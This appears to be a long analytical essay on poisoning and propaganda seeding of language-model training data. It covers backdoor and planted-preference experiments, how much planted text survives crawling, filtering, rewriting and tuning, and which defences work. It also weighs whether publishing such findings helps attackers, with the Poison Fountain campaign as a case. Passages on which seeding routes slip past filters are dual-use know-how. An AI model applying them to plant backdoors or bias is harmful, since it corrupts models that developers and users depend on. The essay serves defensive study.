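The smallest amount of planted text, only slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, shifted the model's preferences. But fine-tuning on clean data removed about four-fifths of the shift, and planting a hundred times as much text made almost no difference to what remained. For a company that wanted chatbots to recommend its aircraft, a shift of two or three percentage points would be little benefit for the effort, although a small bias spread over millions of conversations might still be useful.

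These results also complicate the idea that planting a trigger depends on the number of planted documents, while planting a belief depends on their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues trained a 65-million-weight model on about 260,000 planted tokens, which were 0.01 percent of its data, and a 709-million-weight model on about 284,000, which were only 0.001 percent. The shifts before fine-tuning were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in share. The larger model was also trained on more ordinary text about both companies, but it may have offset that by learning more from each planted passage.

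These preferences may have been unusually easy to change. The models trained without planted text scored between 52 and 55 percent, so the planted text had almost no existing preference to overcome. Training a model to favor one aircraft maker over another, when the web is full of arguments on both sides, is presumably easier than training it to deny that a well-documented massacre happened.

Larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning. At a share of 0.1 percent, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its original shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the triggered behaviour was stronger in larger models after post-training. If both patterns continue, larger models will be more vulnerable to backdoors and less vulnerable to this sort of bias. That is far from certain, because Graf and colleagues'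 largest model was only a tenth the size of Souly and colleagues'.

Beliefs that a model already holds seem to be harder to change. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers continued training an existing model on material containing false claims, then looked for signs of belief in its internal layers. When all the claims were false, the signals eventually reversed. When 90 percent were false, the result was almost the same. At 50 percent the change was partial and came later, and at 10 percent the model's beliefs held overall, though not uniformly.

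Those percentages are shares of the material in an extra stage of training, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.001 percent in the medical study. Few propagandists could supply even a tenth of what a developer trains on at any stage. But they might supply most of a model's training text on an obscure subject.

### How people overread the figure

DFRLab cites Souly and colleagues in its report on propaganda in training data. It says that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of "even very large" models, which it defines as those with 13 billion weights, and that only a full retrain can fix the damage. It doesn't mention the trigger or the gibberish, so a reader would naturally conclude that 250 articles from a Pravda site could change a chatbot's answers about Ukraine.

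DFRLab's own results make that hard to believe. Common Crawl contained nearly 10,000 Doppelgänger pages, 40 times the supposed threshold, yet its researchers detected no trace of them in Llama. The statement about retraining also goes too far, since clean training and fine-tuning weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. Those results don't show how well either method would remove a false belief.

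Some of the overstatement came from members of the research team. In a short notice with the same title as the paper, Davies and Gal (2025) wrote that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". Their next sentence mentions the sizes of the smallest and largest models but doesn't warn that the result may not extend beyond them. Anthropic's longer post includes that warning where it explains why the team thought publication would help defenders more than attackers. In medicine, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government notice on patient safety, reports that "even a small amount" of misinformation can make a model harmful, without giving the amount.

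Advocates of benevolent seeding can make the same mistake. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cited the 250-document result to defend their small set of documents about animals, though they conceded that a general value may need more text. Compassion does not depend on a trigger, and a model's training data already includes an enormous amount of text about how people treat animals. A few hundred essays about kindness would have to compete with that text, just as a few hundred propaganda articles on a famous subject would have to compete with what is already written about it.

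## What stops planted text on its way into a model

In most of the poisoning experiments described so far, researchers put the planted text straight into the training data. Someone who publishes it on the web can't be sure it will get there. A crawler may never copy the page, extraction software may drop the planted text, filters may discard what remains, and post-training may undo what the model learned. Graf and colleagues, who tested planted preferences between rival companies, also estimated the losses along this route in their July 2026 paper.

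### The odds for text on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied text that outsiders add to public discussion areas, such as the comments under a blog post. They estimate the chance that such text ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts outside text}) \times P(\text{text is captured}) \times P(\text{text survives filtering})$$

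With their estimates, this comes to

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13 percent. To get 250 documents into the training data, the number that installed a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a poisoner would need roughly 190,000 attempts.

That figure overstates the difficulty. The first probability covers all crawled pages, most of which don't take comments, so only about 6,000 of the 190,000 attempts would result in a posted comment. A spam operation could probably post that many, and Graf and colleagues conclude that the threat is practical.

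The estimate is rough, however. The team simulated the planted text because posting it on real websites might have harmed the sites or their users. They identified discussion areas from the stored code of each page, which doesn't show whether the site has spam protection, so the first probability may be too high. They also used Common Crawl in place of large AI companies' private crawlers. The last probability comes from one open filtering pipeline, Dolma 3, and another developer's filters could be much stricter or looser. If a pipeline kept only a tenth as much of the planted text, the poisoner would need 1.9 million attempts.

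### What crawlers and extraction software leave out

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reports that more than 35 percent of the 1,000 most popular websites block OpenAI's crawler, up from 5 percent in August 2023. It also reports that Common Crawl's crawler has become the most widely blocked.

Publishers' blocks on crawlers seem to keep out more independent journalism than propaganda. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They count public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media but separate them from outlets whose editorial line a government controls. The controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when the number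 of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled ones changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

Part of the rise comes from applying the 2025 labels to every year, because those labels count the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33 to 82 percent. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19 percent of all English pages by 2025, so controlled outlets are still a tiny part of the corpus. But training data drawn from it will contain fewer independent reports to counterbalance a government's account of an event.

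The Pravda network, by contrast, makes its pages easy for crawlers to find. DFRLab notes that its English-language site gives crawlers an index of its articles. But the number of articles on the site has grown much faster than the number in Common Crawl, so most of the network's output is probably not reaching the archive.

Extraction software then separates the text of each page from menus and other clutter. Advertisements disappear before this point. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because adverts load only when a browser opens the page and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't load pages as a browser does. The articles on Glassbridge's sites went missing for the same reason. When Graf's team loaded 10,000 pages as a browser would, none of the text it could extract from the advertising slots came from an advertiser.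 A company therefore can't put its message into training data just by buying banner adverts.

### What filters check

Some filters apply simple rules, for example about punctuation or document length. Others score a text by how closely it resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia. *AboutMe* (2024) examined ten filters that check either a page's quality or whether it is in English. None of these methods checks whether a statement is true or why somebody published it. One of Graf and colleagues' test comments, which claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, passed every filter in the pipeline. The overall survival rate is low, presumably because the pipeline discards so much of the web for other reasons. Rewording the comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their chances of passing.

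Deduplication, which removes repeated text, is better suited to catching a network that publishes the same story on dozens of sites. Its effect depends on how widely the developer applies it. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can enter the dataset many times. Li and colleagues calculate that full deduplication would have reduced their 118 million articles to 58 million.

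A developer can also block particular sites, though it is hard to draw up a good list. For his self-published audit *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched for documents from 306 web addresses that researchers had linked to the Pravda network. He found 30 such documents per million in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron dataset and 2 per million in the low-quality part. He suggests that sophisticated filters may struggle to detect subtle propaganda.

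Brandizzi's own figures suggest another explanation, which is that the high-quality part of Nemotron may simply contain more competent journalism. The list matched 3,783 Common Crawl documents from 2013. He writes that the network has been operating since at least that year, but NewsGuard dates its launch to 2022 and the American Sunlight Project to 2023. About a third of the matches were in Slovak, and Slovakia has a mainstream newspaper called Pravda. He classified only 2.68 percent of the matching documents as hardcore propaganda. A developer who deleted every document that matched the list would mostly be deleting other material.

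Lists of official websites can also miss propaganda that other sites have copied. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large open training collection, for wording from Chinese state-coordinated media. They found it in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24 percent. Li and colleagues, who searched by web address, found that state media's own sites supplied only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb's multilingual collection. The two teams used different datasets and definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the state's wording arrives through sites that a list of official addresses would miss.

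The Waight team points out in Good Authority, a political science publication, that AI companies could have removed this material before training. To check whether they had, the team gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Any filtering the companies did evidently let much of the material through.

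### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues did this to four kinds of planted text, with 257 to 310 documents of each kind. A planted gibberish response and its trigger survived in 1.2 percent of documents, and text meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0 percent. A trigger for harmful answers survived in 6.7 percent. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent.

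Rewriting therefore protects well against backdoors that depend on exact strings of characters, but poorly against propaganda. If a developer rewrote all its web text and the 1.2 percent rate held, the poisoner who needed 190,000 attempts would need about 16 million. A government spreading a claim would lose only about a third of its documents at this stage.

Rewriting should preserve a sincere writer's claims about as well, but it would remove much of the writer's style. The guide for animal advocates recommends particular uses of emotional language and hedging, which could disappear when another model rewrites the passage as encyclopedic prose.

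### What instruction tuning removes

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example requests and answers, removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models. In the main test, the team formatted the planted text as conversations, which a filter could easily spot. They repeated the test with ordinary prose. The table shows how many percentage points each model's preference for the planted company rose when planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training data, the highest dose.

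| Model weights | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | −0.3 |

Before tuning, the planted text affected every model about equally. After tuning, the ordinary prose no longer had a measurable effect on the two largest models. Differences of two or three points may be noise. In the 709-million-parameter model, for example, a tenth of the dose left an effect of 2.7 points after tuning, while the full dose left 0.9.

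Other experiments give reason to doubt that planted opinions disappear from models of commercial size, which can have hundreds of times as many weights. At the same 0.1 percent share, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* found that planted preferences and factual errors survived in models with up to 7 billion weights, even after a further stage of post-training that rewarded preferred answers. Its experiments used many more comparisons, 50 between products and 50 between facts, and a different tuning recipe. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

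In research on poisoned fine-tuning data, the effect of model size also varies. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models learned harmful behaviour faster on average, but that larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 were probably less susceptible.

Propaganda may also behave differently from brand preferences. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on Chinese state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. This overstates what a web publisher could achieve, because the documents came at the end of pretraining and no post-training followed. But the team found a similar pattern in finished commercial models. Nine annotators blindly compared answers to the same questions asked in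 Chinese and in English, and 75.3 percent of the time they rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. The gap grew with model size.

That comparison can't show which documents caused the gap, and censorship also removes criticism from the rest of the Chinese web. Still, the gap makes it hard to believe that post-training reliably erases political slant from large models. The planted text in Graf and colleagues' experiments was a small addition to a web full of independent writing about Boeing and Airbus. But the Chinese government influences much of what its citizens can publish, so the ordinary text that might dilute its propaganda often supports it.

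### Three seeders compared

The owner of a large network of sites doesn't need anyone's permission to publish, so the first probability in the formula is 1. He can also make every page easy to crawl. But his pages share a limited number of addresses, and a developer who recognises those addresses can discard thousands of pages at once. Deduplication may remove many others. Pages that reach the archive may still have no effect. DFRLab found no trace in Llama of nearly 10,000 archived Doppelgänger pages.

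Someone who posts on other people's pages avoids the blocklist problem because no developer will block thousands of respectable blogs over a few comments. But he doesn't control those pages, so a moderator may delete the comment, the extraction software may drop it, or a filter may reject the whole page because of something the host wrote. The 0.13 percent estimate applies only to people who post this way.

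A sincere author with a good site is as free to publish as the network owner and is less likely to be on a blocklist. Original, well-edited prose also resembles the reference texts that many filters use. Each page is therefore probably much more likely than a comment to get into a model's training data, although Graf and colleagues did not estimate that chance. But a few dozen essays have little effect on what a model learns about a subject that many others have covered. Post-training may also erode that effect, as even unrelated training eroded the compassion that Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught their model.

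If a propagandist pays for original, competent articles and publishes them on his own site, ordinary filters can't distinguish them from a sincere author's work until someone identifies the site and adds it to a blocklist. The advice to write well and keep the work accessible is therefore more useful to a well-funded influence campaign than to a spammer, though such a campaign could probably get the same advice from any marketing firm.

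### Defences, and what they cost sincere writers

A review of AI safety research, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), groups defences against poisoning by when developers use them. Before training, developers can remove suspicious text. During training, they can limit the influence of unreliable examples. Afterwards, they can test the finished model for hidden behaviour or train it again on clean data. Souly and colleagues also mention filtering data before training and trying to draw out a backdoor afterwards.

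Bad text is hard to detect from its content alone. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tested three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. The best scored 0.378 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of alarms that are correct. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned fine-tuning data can survive filtering, in tests that included defenders who knew the attack and its target. Both studies concern fine-tuning data, which contributors or other models supply directly, so they are limited evidence about the detection rate for web pages. But they give developers a reason to check where text comes from as well as what it contains.

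Graf and colleagues propose several ways to keep planted text out of training data. Extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the main article. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different dates and flag new outside text. Website owners could require accounts, limit how often people post and moderate more actively. These measures would protect against outsiders who post on other people's pages, but not against the site's owner. They would also remove a doctor's correction under a misleading health article, or a programmer's answer on an open forum.

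Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, tried filtering by source and subject when it prepared the training data for a model with 30 billion weights that covers 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). In every language, the company removed sites under European Union sanctions and sites from the Pravda network. It still found a good deal of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues believe that no one had filtered training data for propaganda in this way before.

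Bergmanis and colleagues justify the extra filtering of Russian by pointing to Russian law, which restricts favourable writing about LGBT people and under which publicly opposing the invasion of Ukraine can lead to up to 15 years in prison. Russian text on these subjects is therefore likely to be one-sided even when no propagandist wrote it. That is a good reason to distrust the average document, but the filter also deletes an exile's essay against the war and a gay Russian's account of his own life. They acknowledge that they risk losing social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They have not tested the model for political bias, so it is unclear how much propaganda the filter kept out of its answers.

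Ordinary quality filters have similar costs, even without a political purpose. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that such a filter carries "an implied judgment of preferred values". According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters that use Wikipedia and similar collections as their model of good writing tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, and data pipelines also remove minority dialects. Earlier research had shown that the word blocklist for C4, another filtered version of Common Crawl, removes an unusually large share of African American Language, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) then tested 16 automated filters on the dialect. Quality filters could therefore remove sincere writing in a minority dialect while keeping polished text from a fake think tank.

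Deduplication is fairer to sincere writers, because most of them publish a piece only once. The makers of RefinedWeb, another large web dataset, put more computing power into deduplication and skipped quality filtering. According to the survey on data selection, when quality filtering helps at all is an open question.

### Who is more exposed

Small developers rarely crawl the web, so they depend on other people's filtering. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that popular filtered versions of Common Crawl used simplistic methods that often removed pornography and menu text but left much other problematic material. DFRLab expects small developers and those who release their models openly to be the most exposed, because they use more public data and are less likely to check it rigorously. It recommends auditing Common Crawl for propaganda before anyone trains on it, which would help many small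 developers at once. Even Tilde, which paid unusual attention to propaganda, found its English data too large for its own deduplication software and relied on the work of the people who had compiled the datasets.

Graf and colleagues add that developers who publish their data sources and filtering software make them easier for manipulators to study. It is unclear how much this helps manipulators, since rewording comments to get past an open pipeline did not work significantly better in their tests. Open data also lets outsiders such as Li and colleagues find propaganda that they could not look for in a private corpus.

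Language makes a larger difference. Tilde had about 9.8 billion unique tokens of Latvian and 397 billion of English. A million planted tokens would make up about 0.01 percent of the Latvian text but 0.00025 percent of the English, a fortyfold difference. Tilde also trained on its Latvian text more than twice to balance the languages, which would repeat any planted documents too.

For some languages, governments already supply a sizable share of the available text. State media published 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages that remained after FineWeb's filtering, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets. The share was 7.8 percent for Belarusian and 6.8 percent for Khmer, again mostly from controlled outlets. A propagandist working for one of these governments has little need for advice on seeding.

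Waight and colleagues found that training a model on Chinese state-coordinated media also shifted its answers in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems. In *Layer of Truth*, planted false beliefs also carried over to other languages, but more weakly. If a developer filters only English text, planted text in other languages could therefore still affect the answers given to users who write only in English.

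Removing all state media would not solve the problem. State media supply 6.8 percent of the pages in Māori, the same share as in Khmer, but all the Māori pages come from editorially independent broadcasters. A developer who excluded them would lose some of the most reliable Māori text on the web.

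## Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

When Tilde removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data, it presumably relied on researchers who had publicly identified them. The people who run those sites can read the same research. Essays that recommend seeding and experiments that show it works are also available to both attackers and defenders. Whether writers should hold anything back depends largely on which side gains more.

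### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, because a capable person can work those out once he knows what to aim for. Showing that something is possible may be enough to encourage him. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a writer who points out a promising one saves him the search.

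Gwern and Cowen could draw propagandists' attention to writing for language models even if they don't teach informed ones anything new. Their defenders can fairly say that anyone who understood the models already knew they learn from the web. But an official with a propaganda budget can also spend it on television, fake social-media accounts or friendly influencers. If a famous economist tells newspaper readers that writing for models increases their influence, the official may give it higher priority even though he had heard of it before. The effect is probably negligible for an official who already runs such a campaign, but it could be larger for one whose advisers mentioned the idea once and then dropped it.

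Bostrom also describes template hazards, in which people imitate a bad example. One possible case is Brazilek and Tidmarsh's machine-written documents about animals, which attribute apparently invented findings to real institutions. Other well-meaning advocates are the most likely to imitate them, and could spread false statistics across the web without intending to deceive anyone.

Secrecy has dangers too, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If forums began deleting discussions of seeding, propagandists might think the method works better than the experiments show.

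Bostrom set out to catalogue harms, and he leaves aside how they compare with the benefits of the same information.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare how much publishing research that could be misused helps attackers and defenders. They wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first released only in part because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the company that makes the program and then publishes the flaw.

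Shevlane and Dafoe think this custom works well for software. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and most users receive it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw by themselves. The custom works badly for locks. In 2003, locksmiths called a security researcher irresponsible for publishing a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change locks by hand all over the world.

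To judge how much disclosure helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication helps attackers most when they can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone.

State propagandists can come up with the general idea of seeding on their own. The number of documents needed for a backdoor is harder to discover. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to estimate it. Few activists or small agencies could afford to do that, and even a government might not have thought to run the experiment. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly observe that many groups can rebuild something from a published paper, but far fewer could have had the original insight.

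They also object to judging the risk by the most capable attacker. A government that would have managed without the research may be only one of many possible users, and the others may have much less expertise and computing power.

They also don't accept the excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. They want researchers to consider what rule they would like the whole field to follow. That is awkward for promoters of seeding, because Cowen could have said that Gwern had already made the argument, and every later writer can point to both of them, but together they make the method better known.

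How much a publication helps defenders depends on whether they learn anything new from it, whether a good remedy exists and how easily that remedy can spread. Large AI companies employ many of the people most likely to discover a weakness in training data, so a general warning adds little to what these companies know. Small developers, who rely on other people's datasets, may learn more.

A fix for malicious seeding should be easier to distribute than a new lock. Few organisations train large models from scratch, and many of them use the same public datasets, so one better filter could protect many users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this kind of central fix with a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. No central patch can solve that problem, because people everywhere rely on voices to recognise each other.

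Seeding has no complete remedy. Pretraining depends on text that strangers put on the web, and the usual filters don't check whether it is true. A developer who stopped using public text would avoid the danger but lose most of the training data.

Publishing a defence can also help attackers. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they used the detector to screen Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect than unscreened ones. Seeders could in principle use a published filter in the same way, though Graf and colleagues found that rewording comments to suit an open filtering pipeline brought no significant improvement.

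Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They had in mind people who use AI to attack others, such as voters or bank customers. A seeder attacks the model, and the model's developer is in a good position to respond. Seeding is therefore more like a software flaw than most of their examples are, except that no patch will ever remove the vulnerability entirely.

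### A small model of the trade-off

Suppose that $N$ people or groups could attempt malicious seeding, that each tries with probability $q$, and that each attempt succeeds with probability $s$. The expected number of successes is

$$Nqs.$$

This splits the number of serious attempts, earlier called $A$, into $N$ and $q$, and uses $s$ for the chance of success. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers below are invented.

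With 20 potential attackers, a 10 percent chance that each tries ($q$) and a 20 percent chance that an attempt succeeds ($s$), the model's expected number of successful attacks is $20 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.4$. Suppose a publication encourages attackers, raising $q$ to 15 percent, but also leads developers to build defences that halve $s$. The expected number falls to $20 \times 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.3$. If the defences only reduce $s$ to 18 percent, it rises to $20 \times 0.15 \times 0.18 = 0.54$. The two effects cancel when $s$ is a little over 13 percent, because defenders must cut the success rate by a third to offset a 50 percent rise in attempts.

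The average combines governments and small groups, which differ greatly. A government that already seeds has $q = 1$, which no essay can raise. Someone who has barely considered seeding may have a very low $q$, which one persuasive article could multiply several times. The next table assumes five governments that all try, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and 200 small groups, each with a 5 percent chance of success if it tries. It also assumes that 1 percent of the small groups try before publication and 5 percent try afterwards.

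| | Before publication | After, if defences halve $s$ | After, if defences cut $s$ by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five governments | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 200 small groups | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.35 |

Any improvement in defences reduces the governments' successes. Small groups have more successes in both cases, because even halving $s$ can't offset a fivefold increase in attempts. If governments cause most of the harm, publishing looks good as long as developers respond seriously. Counting successes also gives a prank the same weight as a government changing a model's account of a war, which probably makes publication look worse than it is.

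A weakness of the governments' row is the assumption that governments learn nothing about technique from the publication. Better technique is the main thing that attackers already at work can gain from it. If a detailed guide raised the governments' $s$ from 20 to 25 percent and developers did nothing, their expected successes would rise from 1.0 to 1.25.

Timing also matters, because a propagandist can start the day he reads a paper, while developers may need a year to respond. In the first example, 0.4 can be treated as the expected number of successes per year. If $q$ rises to 15 percent at once but $s$ is not halved until the second year, the model gives 0.6 successes in the first year and 0.3 in each later year. Total successes would stay above what they would have been at 0.4 a year until the end of the third year. Warning developers before everyone else would shorten that period.

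### The case for publishing the 250-document result

Anthropic acknowledged in its post about the 250-document experiment that publishing might encourage people to try such attacks. It argued that defenders would still gain more, because a poisoner must put his text online before the developer inspects the training data and the finished model. Developers can look for poisoning at both stages, but they wouldn't if they thought it was impossible. The result also showed that researchers need to build defences that work even when the number of planted documents stays small and fixed.

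Anthropic adds in the post that attackers' main difficulty has been getting any text they control into a developer's corpus, not the number of documents. It reasons that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could always make that page longer.

This is a good argument about people who post on other people's websites. By Graf and colleagues' rough estimate, such a person would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into a training set, and knowing that 250 is the target doesn't make it easier to reach. The argument is less convincing for someone with his own website. He can easily publish 250 pages, but he didn't know whether so few could matter. The older assumption implied that he would need far more, so the new figure gives him a reason to try.

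A longer page may also be a poor substitute for many shorter ones. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to adjust its weights a certain number of times to learn a backdoor. A filter for document length might also discard a very long page.

Even so, the paper improved attackers' technique very little. It used a gibberish backdoor that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had described a year earlier. The new information was mainly the number, and in the model above, a surprising number raises $q$ more than $s$.

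Moving second helps defenders only if they can recognise what they are looking for. Gibberish is fairly easy to spot, both in a corpus and in a model's output. But a false report about a village looks like any other news story, so a developer might inspect both the corpus and the model without noticing it. Moving second therefore helps more against the gibberish attack the team tested than against propaganda.

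The timing of a developer's checks for backdoors also matters. Removing a backdoor may not take the full, expensive retrain that DFRLab describes, since clean training weakened the ones in the experiments, but developers can't count on a steady decline. In one comparison by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps of clean training. A developer who stopped checking after seeing early progress could release a model that was still compromised.

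One reason to warn developers early is that filtering dangerous text before training costs far less than repairing the model afterwards. DFRLab recommends such filtering. Disclosure helps users of already trained models the least, especially if the developer released the weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Within days of the result, Nolan (2025) told readers of Fortune that 250 bad documents could give a model a hidden weakness triggered by a specific phrase. The summary of *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), an article for business readers, warns that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a model, but leaves out the trigger. Those readers mostly buy models instead of training them. They can check any data they use for fine-tuning and question their suppliers, but they can't filter the supplier's corpus. Much of the publicity therefore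 went to people who could neither carry out the attack nor prevent it.

### What a private warning achieved

The best evidence that disclosure can lead to repairs comes from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten datasets that consist of links to images, which each user downloads separately. Some of the web addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users received. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large datasets.

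The team found a related problem in Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but the saved copies that developers train on can preserve it. The team estimated that 6.5 percent of English articles were open to this kind of attack, though it expected bans and limits on editing to prevent anything on that scale. The median for the other languages it examined was 8.2 percent.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. They report that six now come with cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. They also added an option to the most popular download tool to check these hashes. That tool accounted for roughly three-quarters of the requests they recorded. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The team advised Wikimedia to save articles in a random order, or to hold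 each copy back until trusted editors had reviewed recent changes, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either proposal.

Even these fairly simple repairs were incomplete. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version still had no fingerprints for their images. Two older datasets already included fingerprints before the warning, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each checked them. Checking also discards harmless images, because website owners often resize or recompress their pictures. One dataset originally had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A user who required an exact match would lose the other 1.8 million images still online.

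The repairs are on record, but the harm from publication is harder to judge. Before publishing, the team searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the method. It found one suspicious address in one dataset, belonging to a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in the other. The paper contains no comparable search from after publication, so the number of people who got the idea from it is unknown.

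Private warning worked here because identifiable people maintained the datasets and could make a specific change. Carlini and colleagues see no such solution for Common Crawl, which has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no curator who could spot malicious pages. They suggest that developers might trust only material that appears on many websites, but the Pravda network already publishes the same stories on dozens of them. Gwern and Cowen could have told AI companies in advance that they planned to recommend writing for models, but the companies would have had no specific fault to fix, because people can put persuasive text on their own websites without exploiting one.

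### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began openly recruiting people to damage language models. According to Futurism, it supplies links to a practically endless stream of faulty computer code, which website owners can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The project said in a statement that it agrees with AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity. An insider told The Register that regulation could no longer stop a technology that had spread worldwide, and called the project a weapon.

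The project appeared three months after the 250-document result, but timing alone is weak evidence that the result inspired it, and Futurism mentions no research that did. The organisers reportedly work for major American AI companies and, if so, could have learned about poisoning at work. They also want to make models worse in general, whereas the experiment tested how few documents install a hidden trigger. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, general damage grew with the corrupt share of the data, so the 250-document result would not give the organisers reason to think their plan was likely to succeed.

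*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined discussions in online communities polarised about AI, including a Reddit forum devoted to Poison Fountain. Most of the anti-AI actions targeted training data, mainly through image cloaking, which alters pictures so that models learn the wrong things from them. Only 4.6 percent involved data poisoning. The study suggests that a few developers maintain the shared service while most participants promote, discuss or question it.

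A shared service can bring in people whom a research paper would never reach. A website owner can take part without understanding how models learn or writing any faulty code. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the service extends the Goldilocks zone to people with very little skill. It also gives defenders a single target, because a developer who learned to recognise the service's output might be able to discard it from every participating site. Futurism wrote that it remained to be seen whether AI companies could do this easily.

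The press has publicised such efforts whether it approved of them or not. The technology site Stuff (2026) presented data poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience, comparing it to the Alabama bus boycott and to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. TechRadar opposed the idea, arguing that models already make many mistakes and that false information would add to them. An unfriendly article can still be an attention hazard, since a reader who hates AI companies may learn from it that a movement exists. The articles also influence such a reader more than technical papers do, because they give him a cause as well as a method.

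### What watchdogs teach the networks they expose

Organisations that investigate disinformation face the same problem as researchers who study poisoning. DFRLab's audit explains why Common Crawl captured none of the articles DFRLab checked on Glassbridge's sites, and how the Pravda network makes its pages easy to collect. It adds that success varies greatly, often by chance, and that a campaign has to suit the way crawlers work. A propaganda contractor could use the audit to learn which of his methods work.

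Glassbridge's designers fall in the Goldilocks zone, since they can build websites but evidently hadn't noticed the problem. But any competent web developer could have pointed it out, so DFRLab may have saved them only an afternoon's work, if they cared about training data at all.

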